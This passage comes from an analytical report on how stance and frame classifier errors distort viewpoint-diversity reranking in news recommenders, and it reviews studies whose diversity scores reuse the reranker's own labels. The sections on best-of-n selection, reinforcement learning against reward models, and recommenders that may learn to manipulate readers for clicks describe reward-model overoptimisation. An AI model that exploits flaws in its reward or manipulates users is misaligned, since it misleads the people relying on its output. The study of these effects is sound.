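The condition on the variances matters. For example, a poor classifier with $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$ tends to overestimate mild articles and underestimate strongly opposed ones. The fraction is then −0.25, so the articles with the highest scores are on average less opposed than the pool.

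In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, errors follow a power law and tend to be larger for items with a smaller goal. The average goal then falls in proportion to $1/m^{\,b-1}$, where $b$ is now the exponent of the power law. Doubling the cut-off $m$ cuts the average goal to a quarter for $b=3$ and to an eighth for $b=4$. The average goal falls faster when the tail is thinner because the few large errors that occur come almost entirely from items whose goal is close to zero.

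Errors can also do damage when they average zero. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if errors are normal but their spread depends on the item's true value, the items with the widest spread end up on top. If those are bad items, strict selection does worse than picking at random. Suppose the misread 1% of articles, instead of scoring around 4, have scores that average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. They would make up about 13% of the top 1% and 58% of the top 0.1%. Checking whether the classifier overrates satire on average would not reveal this problem.

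By the same logic, the original example is benign in the limit of infinitely strict selection. Its misread articles score around 4 with a spread of 1, but the ordinary articles have a wider spread of 1.41, so the ordinary ones dominate again at high enough scores. The recovery begins only at scores of about 8, and about one article in three million scores higher than that. Any pool that a news site could have would therefore show the decline in the table. A site needs results for its own pool size, because the theorems describe only the limit.

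### Picking the best of many answers

The closest experiments come from research on language models. A reward model is trained on human preferences to predict how much people would like an answer. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Filling one slot from a pool of $n$ articles by viewpoint score is the same operation.

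Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran an early large test. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its preferences between pairs of answers served as training data for other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which then chose the answers. True quality, according to the large model, first rose with $n$ and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. The researchers described the change in quality with

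$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose the formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. Over that range $d$ grows only from 2.4 to 3.2, so quality changes gradually even when the pool becomes 60 times as large.

Reward models with more parameters or more training data declined less. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because normal errors alone would only have slowed the improvement. Their example is a model that learns that longer answers are better, which may be true in its training data but false for very long answers.

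The main weakness of this experiment is that it used one large model in place of people, so it measures how far the small models depart from that model, which may itself misjudge answers. Later work has found that the decline does occur, but not in every case. Khalaf and colleagues constructed a case with 60,000 answers to one prompt, where the score was correct except among its highest values, which ranked the answers in reverse. Quality rose and then collapsed as $n$ grew. They also trained reward models on preferences from a larger model, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong, and found that quality peaked in some cases.

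Gui and colleagues used tasks where a program or answer key can check the answers, so they needed no stand-in judge. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The other six were all on the code-writing task. One model did best when choosing between two answers, and its choices were correct about 6 percentage points less often when it chose among 32. Three others lowered correctness from the start, the worst by about 17 points.

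Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures almost as well as a test designed for the top scores. That weakens the argument that standard tests can't reveal the problem, at least for pools of 32. But Gui and colleagues also prove that an unusual group in the top 0.1% of scores barely affects the choice until the pool has about 1,000 items, so a good result from a small pool doesn't guarantee one from a larger pool.

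How far this carries over to news depends partly on the variety and size of the article pool. The answers in these experiments came from one language model responding to one prompt, whereas a news pool mixes columns, live blogs, interviews and satire from many writers, so it should contain more kinds of text that a classifier handles badly. But a pool about a single issue is usually far smaller than the thousands of answers Gao and colleagues used to test their formula.

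The third difference is that a reward model's score is supposed to show how good an answer is, while a stance classifier's probability shows only how confident it is in a label. Developers train reward models to pick the better of two answers, but they train stance classifiers to choose a label. A short editorial that says "we have mild doubts about the charge" may get 0.99, and a devastating but subtle critique may get 0.70. A reranker that sorts by this number may therefore find the articles whose opposition is most obvious instead of those whose opposition is strongest. This could be helpful if obvious articles are less often misclassified. It is harmful if the classifier is most confident about articles that use one side's standard phrases, because satire uses them too.

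### Search rerankers that score more documents

Search engines offer evidence about pool size. Like news recommenders, they retrieve candidates and then score them. Their scoring model is slower than the retrieval step and judges how well each document matches the query. Sending it more candidates should help, because some relevant documents are far down the first list.

*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested this with strong first-stage retrieval and with private datasets that the models could not have seen in training. The abstract as revised in 2025 reports that the best rerankers at first improved results as they scored more documents, but the benefit gradually shrank and quality could fall beyond a certain number. The paper's first version also reported that rerankers frequently gave high scores to documents that shared neither words nor meaning with the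 query. The revised abstract omits this claim, so the claim is weaker evidence for confident errors than the decline in quality is.

Other studies show a mixed picture:

| Test | Candidates scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the web | 1,000, or fewer depending on the query | About 15 times fewer candidates gave equally good results |
| Scanned and visual documents, two versions of one reranker | 5 to 100 | One rose from 63.7 to 70.2 points; the other peaked at 71.1 with 20 to 25 candidates and ended at 70.5 |
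| Web questions for a research agent | 10 to 50 | Answers stopped improving, or got worse, beyond 30 or 40 |
| Half-remembered items | Up to 300 | Best at 50 |

The first row comes from *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth* (2026) and the second from *RidgeRank* (2026). The third comes from *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), whose reranker reads all the documents at once. The paper suggests that a very long input may reduce the reranker's performance, a cause unrelated to scoring errors. The last row comes from *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026), which concludes that lower-ranked candidates add more noise than relevance.

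*Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) found that going from 50 to 100 candidates brought in only eight more documents known to be relevant, and that the changes in quality were too small to distinguish from zero. The paper also notes that new documents that displaced earlier ones sometimes had no human judgement, so some of the apparent errors may have been relevant documents that nobody had checked. The same could happen in a test of opposing articles if people labelled only part of the pool.

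Most of these results show diminishing returns, and the declines are usually small. Extreme scores probably don't cause all of the decline. The first stage puts the likeliest documents at the top, so each further batch contains fewer relevant ones but just as many chances for a mistake. A news pool that grows by adding older or less related articles would have the same problem. For example, an article attacking a new standard for phone chargers might get a high score for opposing "the charge". A pool that grows because more outlets cover the city charge would not have this problem, so only the kinds of article that the scorer misreads would matter.

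A direct test on news would be fairly easy to run. A site could rank random subsets of 50, 500 and 5,000 articles by viewpoint score and have people read the top five from each without seeing the scores. Testing many subsets of each size would show at which pool size the highest-scoring articles stop being genuine opposing articles.

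## Rerankers that learn from the classifier and from clicks

The rerankers described so far apply a rule that an operator has set, such as a quota or a weight. Many recommenders also learn from results, such as what readers clicked yesterday. Such a system can come to favour articles that the classifier mislabels, although nobody designed it to. This can happen when developers include the viewpoint score in what the system learns to maximize, or when the system learns only from clicks and a quota of labels limits its choices.

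### Whether a trained reranker is an adversary

Manheim and Garrabrant's strict definition of adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own aims, such as a publisher who tailors articles to the classifier. Gao and colleagues define it more loosely, as a trained model actively manipulating the measure. In 2022 they considered their own models too weak to do this, but thought later systems might be able to.

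Like such a publisher, a trained reranker adjusts to whatever raises its reward, including flaws in the classifier that nobody has noticed. If the classifier gives satirical columns high opposing scores, training moves them up the list. But the reranker has no aim beyond the reward its developers wrote, and it can end up favouring mislabelled articles without any concept of a wrong label. It also can't rewrite articles, so it can exploit only the errors already in the pool.

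This limits the damage to any single list. If the reward is relevance plus a weighted viewpoint score, the best list training can find is the one that sorting by the same sum would produce, so the misclassified articles near the top are the ones the previous section described.

A reranker can learn to do more than sort articles when its training reward includes readers' later visits. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that a recommender trained this way can implicitly learn to influence readers if that brings more clicks. Even so, a trained reranker is better understood as a strong form of selection than as an adversary. It is closest to an adversary when it maximizes clicks under a quota, because getting clicks then conflicts with the purpose of the quota.

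### The viewpoint score as part of the reward

In reinforcement learning, the system shows a list, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to show high-reward lists more often. A developer who wanted more opposing articles could add the viewpoint score to the reward. If angry columns from the *Courier* earned high rewards, the system would learn to show more of them, including any that support the city charge.

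There appears to be no published news recommender whose reward includes a stance or frame score. A close relative is the system that Singha Roy, Tragos and colleagues (2024) present in *Simulating Real-World News Consumption*, which has a reward for diversity:

$$R=(1-d_u)\,r_c+d_u\,(1-S_u)$$

Here $d_u$ measures how widely the reader's past articles range across topics, $r_c$ is how relevant the chosen article is to the one the reader actually clicked, and $S_u$ is its similarity to everything the reader clicked in that session. For a reader with $d_u=0.6$, an unfamiliar article with $r_c=0.5$ and $S_u=0.2$ gets 0.68, while a familiar one with $r_c=0.9$ and $S_u=0.9$ gets 0.42.

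The researchers trained the system on simulated readers, whose clicks came from a model fitted to logs from the MIND news dataset. They then compared its ten-article lists with 300 real sessions. For readers with broad interests, the lists covered more topics than those of SlateQ, an earlier method (0.630 against 0.604 on a scale up to 1). They were about as good as SlateQ's at including the articles that readers had clicked (0.154 against 0.157). The paper doesn't report results for the system trained without the diversity term, so it is unclear how much of the wider coverage comes from the reward. Diversity here also means distance between embeddings and number of topics, neither of which involves an article's viewpoint.

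Suppose a site replaced $1-S_u$ with a viewpoint score. In this design the reward depends on the article the reader clicks, so an article's average reward is its click rate times the reward for a click. Assume a supporter of the charge clicks on 4% of genuine opposing articles and 12% of articles that support it. Each click earns 1 point, plus a bonus of 1 if the classifier labels the article as opposing.

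| Article | Clicks per 100 showings | Reward per click | Reward per 100 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the charge, labelled opposing | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Supports the charge, labelled opposing | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Supports the charge, labelled supportive | 12 | 1 | 12 |

The mislabelled article gets the highest reward, and the genuine opposing article gets less than an ordinary agreeable one. Raising the bonus above 2 would put the genuine article ahead of the ordinary one, but the mislabelled article would still get three times the genuine one's reward. Giving the bonus for each showing instead of each click would narrow the gap, with 112 points for the mislabelled article and 104 for the genuine one. A system that always picks the highest reward would still put the mislabelled article first.

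Training can also remove some classifier errors, because a model that learns to predict viewpoint scores from an article's text and outlet can't reproduce errors unrelated to either. In the earlier example, true opposition and classifier error varied equally, so an article's true opposition averaged half its score. If half of the error variance is unrelated to text or outlet and training removes it, that fraction rises to 1/1.5, or two thirds. The remaining errors are consistent ones, such as those based on tone or outlet.

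A weaker study, *Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning* (Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo, 2026), uses an automatic score more directly. It trained a recommender for BBC News articles on the output of a sentiment classifier. The articles had no hand-made labels, so the labels came from a vote among four existing sentiment tools. The reward was a placeholder because the study had no data from readers.

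The paper concludes that the system learned to recommend positive news whatever the current sentiment. But for negative articles, its table of learned values gives 8.749 to recommending more negative news and 8.742 to recommending positive news. Differences this small are weak evidence of what readers would get. The evaluation is more instructive. It compares the recommendations with labels from the same sentiment model that guided them, so an article the model misclassified would count as a success.

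At least one reinforcement-learning recommender, *DRN* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), has run in a commercial news app. Its reward combined clicks with how active readers were, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019). The system also showed some less certain choices to keep its recommendations varied, but the reward had no viewpoint term.

Language models provide better evidence on what happens when training continues for too long. Besides the best-of-$n$ tests, Gao and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning to write answers that a reward model would score highly. True quality, as judged by their larger stand-in model, again rose and then fell. It followed

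$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. By this formula quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the reward and true quality than best-of-$n$ did, but reached a higher peak. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early, with no measurable gain in the quality reached at a given distance.

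For a site, the equivalent penalty would keep the trained reranker close to its original ranking. If the result carries over from text-generating models to rerankers, the penalty would limit harm only by limiting how much the ranking changes.

### A quota of labels with clicks as the goal

The viewpoint score doesn't have to be in the reward. A site can train its recommender on clicks alone and then require a certain share of articles labelled as opposing. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) do this for news categories in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*. If each article has one label, their method multiplies its click-based probability by a factor for that label:

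$$\tilde p(i\mid u)\;\propto\;\frac{\tilde p(c_i)}{p(c_i)}\;p_\theta(i\mid u)$$

The last term is the original probability that reader $u$ interacts with article $i$. The fraction divides the site's target share for the article's label $c_i$ by the share the recommender currently gives that label. If opposing articles now get 10% and the target is 25%, the factor is 2.5. Every article labelled as opposing gets the same factor, so a mislabelled article that was three times as likely to appear as a genuinely opposing one is still three times as likely.

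Kruse and colleagues tested the method on past data from *Ekstra Bladet*, using the editors' categories. Moving the recommendations towards the editors' mix slightly improved click prediction, while moving them towards equal shares of each category generally made it worse. A small loss in clicks would be harder to interpret if a classifier supplied stance labels, because readers might be accepting opposing articles or the classifier might have mislabelled articles that don't oppose their views.

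The effect can grow if the site keeps learning from clicks. Take the pool in which the classifier has labelled 52 articles as opposing, 28 correctly and 24 wrongly, and the click rates assumed above:

1. The reranker shows the 52 articles equally often, so 54% of the opposing slots hold genuine opposing articles.
2. Out of 10,000 showings, the genuine articles get about 5,385 and the mislabelled ones 4,615. At 4% and 12%, that yields about 215 and 554 clicks.
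3. In the next round, the reranker shows each article in proportion to its clicks. The genuine share is now 215 out of 769, or 28%.
4. The same step brings the share down to 11.5% and then to 4%.

After $t$ rounds, the odds of a slot holding a genuine article are

$$\frac{28}{24}\times\left(\frac{0.04}{0.12}\right)^{t}$$

The quota appears to be met in every round, and the click rate on these slots rises from 7.7% in the first round to 11.7% in the fourth. An editor who saw both figures would conclude that readers were becoming more receptive to opposing views.

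*Diversity in news recommendations using contextual bandits* (2022) describes how maximizing clicks alone can over-expose some articles and under-represent others. The quota prevents this between labels but not within a label.

### How much less readers click on opposing news

The 4% and 12% are assumptions, and the speed of the decline depends on their ratio. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of 1,000 American readers in nine political groups. Simulated click rates averaged 0.64 for a recommender that chose articles like-minded readers had liked, and 0.41 for one that chose articles from readers with different leanings, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Both rates are far higher than the assumed ones, but only the ratio matters for the share.

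| Click rates, agreeable against opposing | Ratio | Genuine share after 1 round | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, 12% and 4% | 3.0 | 28% | 11.5% | 4% |
| Core conservatives in the simulation, 0.77 and 0.37 | 2.1 | 36% | 21% | 11% |
| All simulated readers, 0.64 and 0.41 | 1.6 | 43% | 32% | 23% |
| Politically disengaged readers in the simulation, 0.41 and 0.37 | 1.1 | 51% | 49% | 46% |

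The averages probably understate the difference between individual articles, because the second recommender's lists also included articles on the reader's own side. In an example from Earl and colleagues, a solid liberal has a 94% chance of interacting with a very liberal article on abortion and a 10% chance with a very conservative one.

But the simulation assumes the preference it appears to measure. It uses survey answers about political opinions to make readers more likely to click on articles they agree with, and it assigns each article the leaning of its outlet. It can show how a recommender would respond to readers who prefer agreeable news, but not how strong that preference is among real readers.

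Other evidence points the same way and has similar weaknesses. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) describes a 2021 simulation in which readers who started with extreme news later got even more extreme news, and readers shown more extreme news upvoted a larger share of it. Earl and colleagues also cite Alam and colleagues as showing that recommenders can favour particular stances, often those that most readers already hold. Nobody had checked the stance labels in the study by Alam and colleagues.

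The ratio could be smaller on a real site, because a mislabelled article and a genuine one might get the same number of clicks if their headlines are equally neutral. Their reading times would then differ more clearly, so a recommender that learns from reading time could drift faster than one that learns from clicks.

### What would slow the decline

None of these studies shows the decline in a deployed recommender. Kruse and colleagues used past data and left live and long-term effects to future work. Earl and colleagues simulated their political readers, and *DRN* ran live but without a viewpoint quota. Showing the decline would require people to label the opposing articles that readers saw over several rounds of learning.

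A recommender with a fixed click model would not drift, because new clicks wouldn't change its scores, but it would keep any preference for agreeable articles it had already learned. Fixing only the viewpoint weight would not prevent drift. If a site regularly retrained the click-trained part of the score that Dattawad and colleagues use, the order of articles could change while the frame weight stayed the same.

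News also goes out of date quickly. Earl and colleagues gave each simulated reader only 20 past interactions for this reason. Suppose that in every round a share $\tau$ of the opposing slots goes to new articles, of which 54% are genuine, and clicks decide the rest. At a ratio of 3 to 1, the genuine share $q$ settles where

$$q=0.54\,\tau+(1-\tau)\,\frac{q}{3-2q}$$

| Slots for new articles in each round | Genuine share in the long run |
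|---|---|
| None | close to 0% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 34% |
| All | 54% |

Showing randomly chosen articles from the 52 would have the same effect as showing new ones. The effect depends on the turnover between updates, and *Reinforcement Learning Applications* notes that a system like *DRN* may update after every recommendation. If two articles have click rates of 4% and 12%, the expected difference is twice its standard error after about 90 showings of each. On a busy page, an article would have to disappear very quickly to be shown too few times for this comparison.

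Some new articles also start with an advantage. A recommender that predicts clicks from text can learn that supporters of the charge like columns about exhaust fumes and selfish drivers. It will then rank the next such column highly before anyone has clicked on it, and if the classifier mistakes the column's anger for opposition to the charge, the reranker will count it toward the opposing quota. When new articles replace old ones, the old click counts disappear but the learned preference remains.

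## What experiments on viewpoint reranking measured

Nearly all published tests of viewpoint rerankers report that diversity increased. What that increase means for readers depends on where the labels used to measure it came from. When researchers measure diversity with the same labels the reranker used, a misclassified article helps the reranker meet its target and also counts towards the measured diversity.

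| Study | What the reranker acted on | What the researchers scored with |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Party mentions and sentiment | The same automatic labels |
| Dattawad and colleagues | Frames from a classifier | Frames from the same classifier |
| Mulder and colleagues | Four framing functions | Topic labels, partly from the same topic model |
| Lee and colleagues | Predicted stance | Human labels, apparently |
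| Ghosh and colleagues | Guessed gender and ethnicity of people | Self-reported gender and human labels for ethnicity |

### Quotas on party mentions

Li and colleagues calculated lists of 20 articles for 15,339 readers of *Ekstra Bladet*. They took three existing neural recommenders, added rerankers that aim at fixed shares of party mentions and sentiment, and compared the results with their own system, which aims at the same shares. One of their measures is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has an equal share of the list and 1 when a single group fills it. With $n$ groups and shares $p_i$, this form reproduces the paper's target values:

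$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|p_i-p_j|}{2(n-1)}$$

The party quotas of 15%, 15%, 15%, 15% and 40% correspond to a coefficient of 0.25. Without reranking, the three recommenders scored 0.87 to 0.88, about the same as a random list. With the most exact reranker, all three scored 0.250, as did Li and colleagues' own system. For sentiment, the coefficient fell from 0.54–0.65 to its target of 0.133.

The algorithm uses the articles' labels to fill its quota, and the coefficient is then calculated from the same labels. A match between the quota and the coefficient shows that the software works, but the match would be just as exact if half of the labels were wrong.

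Li and colleagues deliberately set no quota for news category, which the newspaper assigns rather than a model. The party mix of the lists changed completely, but the mix of categories stayed about the same. One recommender's category coefficient went from 0.832 to between 0.819 and 0.828, and another's got slightly worse. No one set a quota for genuine opposition either, and there is no reason to assume it changed along with the party labels.

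Articles that name only opposition parties make up 0.88% of the data, but the quota reserves 15% of every list for them. If that share holds for the test pool of more than 4,400 articles, about 39 articles have to fill some 46,000 places, or almost 1,200 each, compared with about 70 for an average article. If 20 of those articles were wrongly tagged, about half of the "opposition" places would be wrong across the whole readership. Party names are easy to detect, so tagging errors may be rare, but an article that names an opposition party and attacks it would appear in just as many lists.

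The study gives no click-prediction figure for the reranked neural lists, so what the quotas cost those recommenders in relevance is unknown.

### A rising weight on frames

Dattawad and colleagues do report the loss in relevance. They varied the weight on frame similarity from 1 to −1, where negative values favour frames unlike those in the reader's history, and repeated each run five times. They measured relevance by AUC, the chance that the recommender ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader didn't. Guessing gives 50%. Their diversity measures included Calibration, a RADio metric that compares the labels in a list with those in the reader's history. On the scale below, 0 means identical mixes of labels and 100 means no overlap.

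| Frame weight | Portuguese: frame Calibration | Portuguese: AUC | Danish: frame Calibration | Danish: category Calibration | Danish: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 | 71.1 | 60.5 |
| 0 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| −0.1 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 62.9 | 70.8 | 61.0 |
| −0.4 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 59.6 |
| −1 | 78.5 | 66.8 | 65.5 | 74.4 | 56.3 |

On the Portuguese data, a moderate weight gives a better trade-off. At −0.4, the reranker achieves 71% of the full rise in Calibration with about a quarter of the loss in AUC. On the Danish data, −0.4 gives better results than −1 in every column. The paper reports a Danish loss of one or two points of AUC, which fits −0.4. At −1 the loss is five points, nearly half of the recommender's advantage over guessing.

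The weight of 1 in the top row favours articles framed like the ones the reader has already read, so it should move the list closer to the reader's history. It did so on the Portuguese data, but on the Danish data the list moved further away, slightly more than it did at a weight of −1.

Part of the reason may be that Calibration treats narrowing and broadening alike. Ignoring rank, an all-economic list scores 56 for a reader whose history is half economic and half moral, and so does a half-economic, half-moral list for a reader whose history is all economic. The Danish readers' histories already covered 11.8 of the 15 frames on average, compared with 3.8 in the Portuguese-language data. A list concentrated on a few of those frames would differ from a Danish reader's history without offering anything new. At −1, Danish readers got an average of only 0.20 frames they hadn't met before, compared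 with 1.8 for Portuguese-language readers.

The Danish category column comes closest to an independent check, because the newspaper assigned the categories. At −1, category Calibration rose by 3.7 points and frame Calibration by 2.5. The reranker moved readers away from their usual subjects at least as much as from their usual frames.

The frame columns rely on the same classifier that was used to train the reranker's frame encoder. If that classifier assigned frames by headline length, the encoder would learn to group articles by headline length, the reranker would pick headlines of unfamiliar lengths, and frame Calibration would still rise. Dattawad and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem. They list error propagation from the classifier as an important limitation, say that misclassified articles may distort the scores, and advise caution in interpreting the differences.

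### Topic distance as a stand-in for viewpoint

Mulder and colleagues avoided scoring their reranker purely on its own output, but the measure they chose has a different weakness. They collected 214 Dutch opinion pieces on four topics: Black Lives Matter, the coronavirus, the American elections and the power of big technology companies. For each piece the reranker picked three others on the same topic. They then calculated the average distance between the articles in a list:

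$$\text{distance}(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\text{distance}_{\text{channels}}(i,j)+\tfrac12\,\text{distance}_{\text{topics}}(i,j)$$

Half of the comparison uses the two texts' channels, which are 20 broad subject categories, and the other half uses the themes that a topic model finds in them. Average diversity rose from 0.55 when the reranker used only relevance to 0.79 when it used only framing. Relevance, measured by shared search terms, fell from 0.58 to 0.27.

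Neither half of the distance depends on which side an author takes. A column that supports the city charge and discusses asthma would be close to one that opposes the charge and discusses asthma, but far from one that supports it and discusses tram timetables.

The reranker also compared how articles define their problem with the same topic model that was used to measure diversity, so the measure overlaps with the reranker it evaluates, as Mulder and colleagues note. An earlier study by Tintarev and colleagues kept the topic model out of its reranker for this reason and reached a diversity of only 0.41.

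Mulder and colleagues tuned the weights of the four framing functions, allowing each a value between 0.1 and 0.4. In all four topics, the best combination gave moral judgement the minimum of 0.1 and gave causes and treatments a combined weight of 0.7 or 0.8. The system compares causes and treatments by subject category alone. Moral judgement, which it measures by sentiment, is the only function that takes account of an author's attitude.

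The reranker also kept choosing the same articles. With three recommendations per piece, an article appears in three lists on average, whatever the method. But the most frequently chosen article appeared two to four times as often when lists were ranked by framing as when they were ranked by relevance, and the framing lists drew on fewer publishers. Mulder and colleagues suspect that a few outliers were responsible. That is plausible, because an article that differs from all the others will score well as an addition to every list. In the city-charge pool, such an article might be a motor-show review that mentions the charge once. This resembles the extremal case of Goodhart's law, except that the quantity being maximized is distance instead of a viewpoint score.

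### What Blendle's readers clicked

The same team then tested the reranker on real readers, which is rare in this field. They selected 2,076 active Blendle users who had clicked on at least four recommendations below articles in the previous two weeks. They split these users at random into two groups, each with 1,038 readers according to *Multiperspectivity in online news* (Mulder, 2020), the master's thesis behind the paper. Six mornings a week for two weeks, the team chose two articles from the users' homepage and placed three recommendations below each. One group got the most relevant articles, and the other got the ones that differed most in framing.

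Readers in the diversified group clicked on recommendations less often. Of those who finished the original article, 8.7% clicked on a given diversified recommendation, compared with 11% for a relevant one. For the whole set of three, the rates were 25% and 31%. Only the difference for the set was statistically significant, and the researchers describe reading behaviour as largely comparable. But both click rates were about a fifth lower in the diversified group. The difference for single articles is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is better read as an uncertain loss than as no loss.

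Among readers who opened a recommended article, the two groups were about equally likely to finish it and to mark it as a favourite. This would be encouraging if the diversified articles really argued against the readers' views, but the team did not ask readers about this and calls the lack of user judgements a notable omission. Similar completion rates would be unsurprising if many of the articles were about something else or shared the reader's view.

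The lost clicks are just as hard to interpret. Readers may have avoided views they disliked, or they may have skipped articles that had little to do with what they had just read, since relevance had fallen by half in the offline test. Articles with a picture or many favourites got more clicks in the diversified group but not in the other group, perhaps because readers fall back on such cues when the headlines don't obviously connect to the article above them.

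The pandemic also narrowed the range of topics in the test. Of the 24 articles with recommendations, 18 were about the coronavirus, four about the American elections, two about technology companies and none about Black Lives Matter. The reranker had 52 coronavirus articles to choose from. If it favoured outliers as strongly as it did offline, some readers saw the same few articles repeatedly.

Tintarev and colleagues got a different result. They asked 15 people to choose between a diversified article and an ordinary one, and two-thirds preferred the ordinary one. Mulder and colleagues argue that their setting was more realistic because readers didn't know they were being compared. Neither test shows how many of the diversified articles contained an opposing view.

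### A simulation with predicted stance

The most favourable evidence for imperfect labels comes from the Korean K-News-Stance project. Lee and colleagues simulated ten readers, each of whom had just read one article. A text-search model found the 20 most similar articles in a new collection covering four issues. The researchers then reordered these using two versions of Maximal Marginal Relevance, a method that builds a list from articles unlike those already on it. One version compared only the texts. The other also counted two articles as further apart if their predicted stances differed.

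To measure diversity, they sorted the recommended articles into progressive, moderate and conservative and calculated the entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{x}q_x\log q_x$$

Here $q_x$ is the share of leaning $x$ in the list. Entropy is 0 if all the articles have the same leaning and highest if the three leanings are equally common.

| Method | Diversity, 5 articles | Precision, 5 articles | Diversity, 10 articles | Precision, 10 articles |
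|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity only | 0.535 | 1.000 | 0.723 | 0.983 |
| Standard reranking | 0.622 | 0.975 | 0.764 | 0.969 |
| Reranking with predicted stance | 0.647 | 0.983 | 0.793 | 0.971 |

Precision in this table is the paper's measure of relevance and has nothing to do with stance.

The entropy was probably calculated from human labels. The two annotators of the original dataset labelled the new articles by hand, and the researchers manually translated each stance into a political leaning, issue by issue. They don't say outright that they used these labels for the diversity score, but the labels would have had little purpose otherwise, because the project's other case study, on bias in news outlets, uses predicted stances.

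This may be the only news experiment described here in which a reranker used predicted stance and the result was judged by people's labels. The five-article lists improved by 0.112, but 0.087 of that came from standard reranking without stance labels. The predicted stances added the other 0.025. If entropy is calculated with base-2 logarithms, changing one list from four progressive articles and one conservative to three and two raises its entropy by 0.25. An average gain of 0.025 is therefore equivalent to making that change in one of every ten lists, or to one article in 50. The paper gives no margin of error. The gain for ten-article lists, 0.029, is also positive, but those lists come from the same readers and the same candidate articles.

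The conditions also limited how much the reranker could favor misclassified articles. It chose five articles from 20, which left little room for extreme errors to rise to the top. Predicted stance affected only the distance between articles, so the reranker did not select for especially high scores. The simulated readers didn't click, and relevance meant resemblance to a single article, which gave mislabelled agreeable articles less of an advantage than a click history would. In the main dataset, the three stances are about equally common. If that was also true of the new collection, opposing articles were common enough that precision among the articles labelled as opposing would have been fairly good even with a third of all labels wrong.

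The simulation therefore supports only the claim that stance labels with about two-thirds accuracy can add a little genuine variety to a short list when the pool is small and balanced and the ranking does not favor misclassified articles. The researchers could also have scored the same lists with the predicted stances, which would have shown how much a site's own dashboard overstates the gain.

### Promoted articles that nobody read

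None of the news studies described here had people read the articles a reranker moved up and count how many really opposed the reader's view. Lee and colleagues come closest, because people had labelled the articles, but they report only the overall entropy, not how many promoted articles had a wrong label.

In the Blendle trial, the diversified group saw at most 72 different recommended articles, three below each of 24 pieces. Two annotators could read them in a few days.

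Unchecked labels can also create a pattern that looks like a finding. Alam and colleagues studied ordinary recommenders, without reranking, on German news about migration. They compared the predicted stances of recommended articles with those of articles people had already read. The two were correlated for the three text-based recommenders, and the researchers conclude that these systems amplify readers' opinions. But a classifier that labels texts by their wording tends to give similar texts the same label, right or wrong, and text-based recommenders select similar texts. Some agreement between reading history and recommendations would therefore appear even if many of the labels were wrong.

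The fourth recommender used a network of people, places and organizations instead of the articles' wording, and it showed the least bias. This result fits both the researchers' explanation and the one in this report.

### Ranking people by guessed gender and ethnicity

The closest controlled test of a reranker with unreliable labels involved people rather than news. Ghosh and colleagues took rankings in which some groups were under-represented near the top and corrected them with an algorithm that LinkedIn had developed and used in its job candidate search. The algorithm requires a group that makes up a share $p$ of the pool to have at least $\lfloor pk\rfloor$ members ($pk$ rounded down) in the first $k$ places. A group with a 10% share gets at least one of the first 10 places and at least two of the first 20. Subject to this rule, the algorithm places people with higher scores higher.

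The researchers ran the reranker once with reliable labels and once with labels predicted by software, and scored both rankings using the reliable labels. They measured whether each group's share of the reranked list matched its share of the article pool, and how evenly attention would be spread across the groups if it declined with rank.

The first experiments used simulated people. They tested six target mixes of three or four ethnic groups, each group containing 1,000 people with random scores between 0 and 1, and produced a final list of 300. Each simulation ran 100 times at each level of label accuracy, from 10% to 100%. The lists became less fair as label errors increased, and at some levels of accuracy the corrected list was less fair than the uncorrected one. The lowest accuracies are unrealistic, because even a random guess among three groups is right a third of the time. Scores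 did not depend on group, so mislabelled people had no systematic advantage, but the correction could still make the list less fair.

The researchers then used three real rankings. Gender labels came from the people's own profiles. For ethnicity, three paid workers looked at each photograph and the majority decided the label. Five programs guessed labels from names or faces, and the researchers combined their guesses into four sets.

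| Ranking | People | Uncorrected list | Corrected with guessed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players by rating | 3,251 | Very uneven, with White and Asian men over-represented | Closer to the uncorrected list than to the one with reliable labels; one set of labels made it less fair than no correction |
| Startup founders by funding | 3,308 | The most even of the three | Hispanic men stayed under-represented |
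| Equestrian athletes by ranking | 1,115 | Very uneven | Much fairer on average, but some groups lost out |

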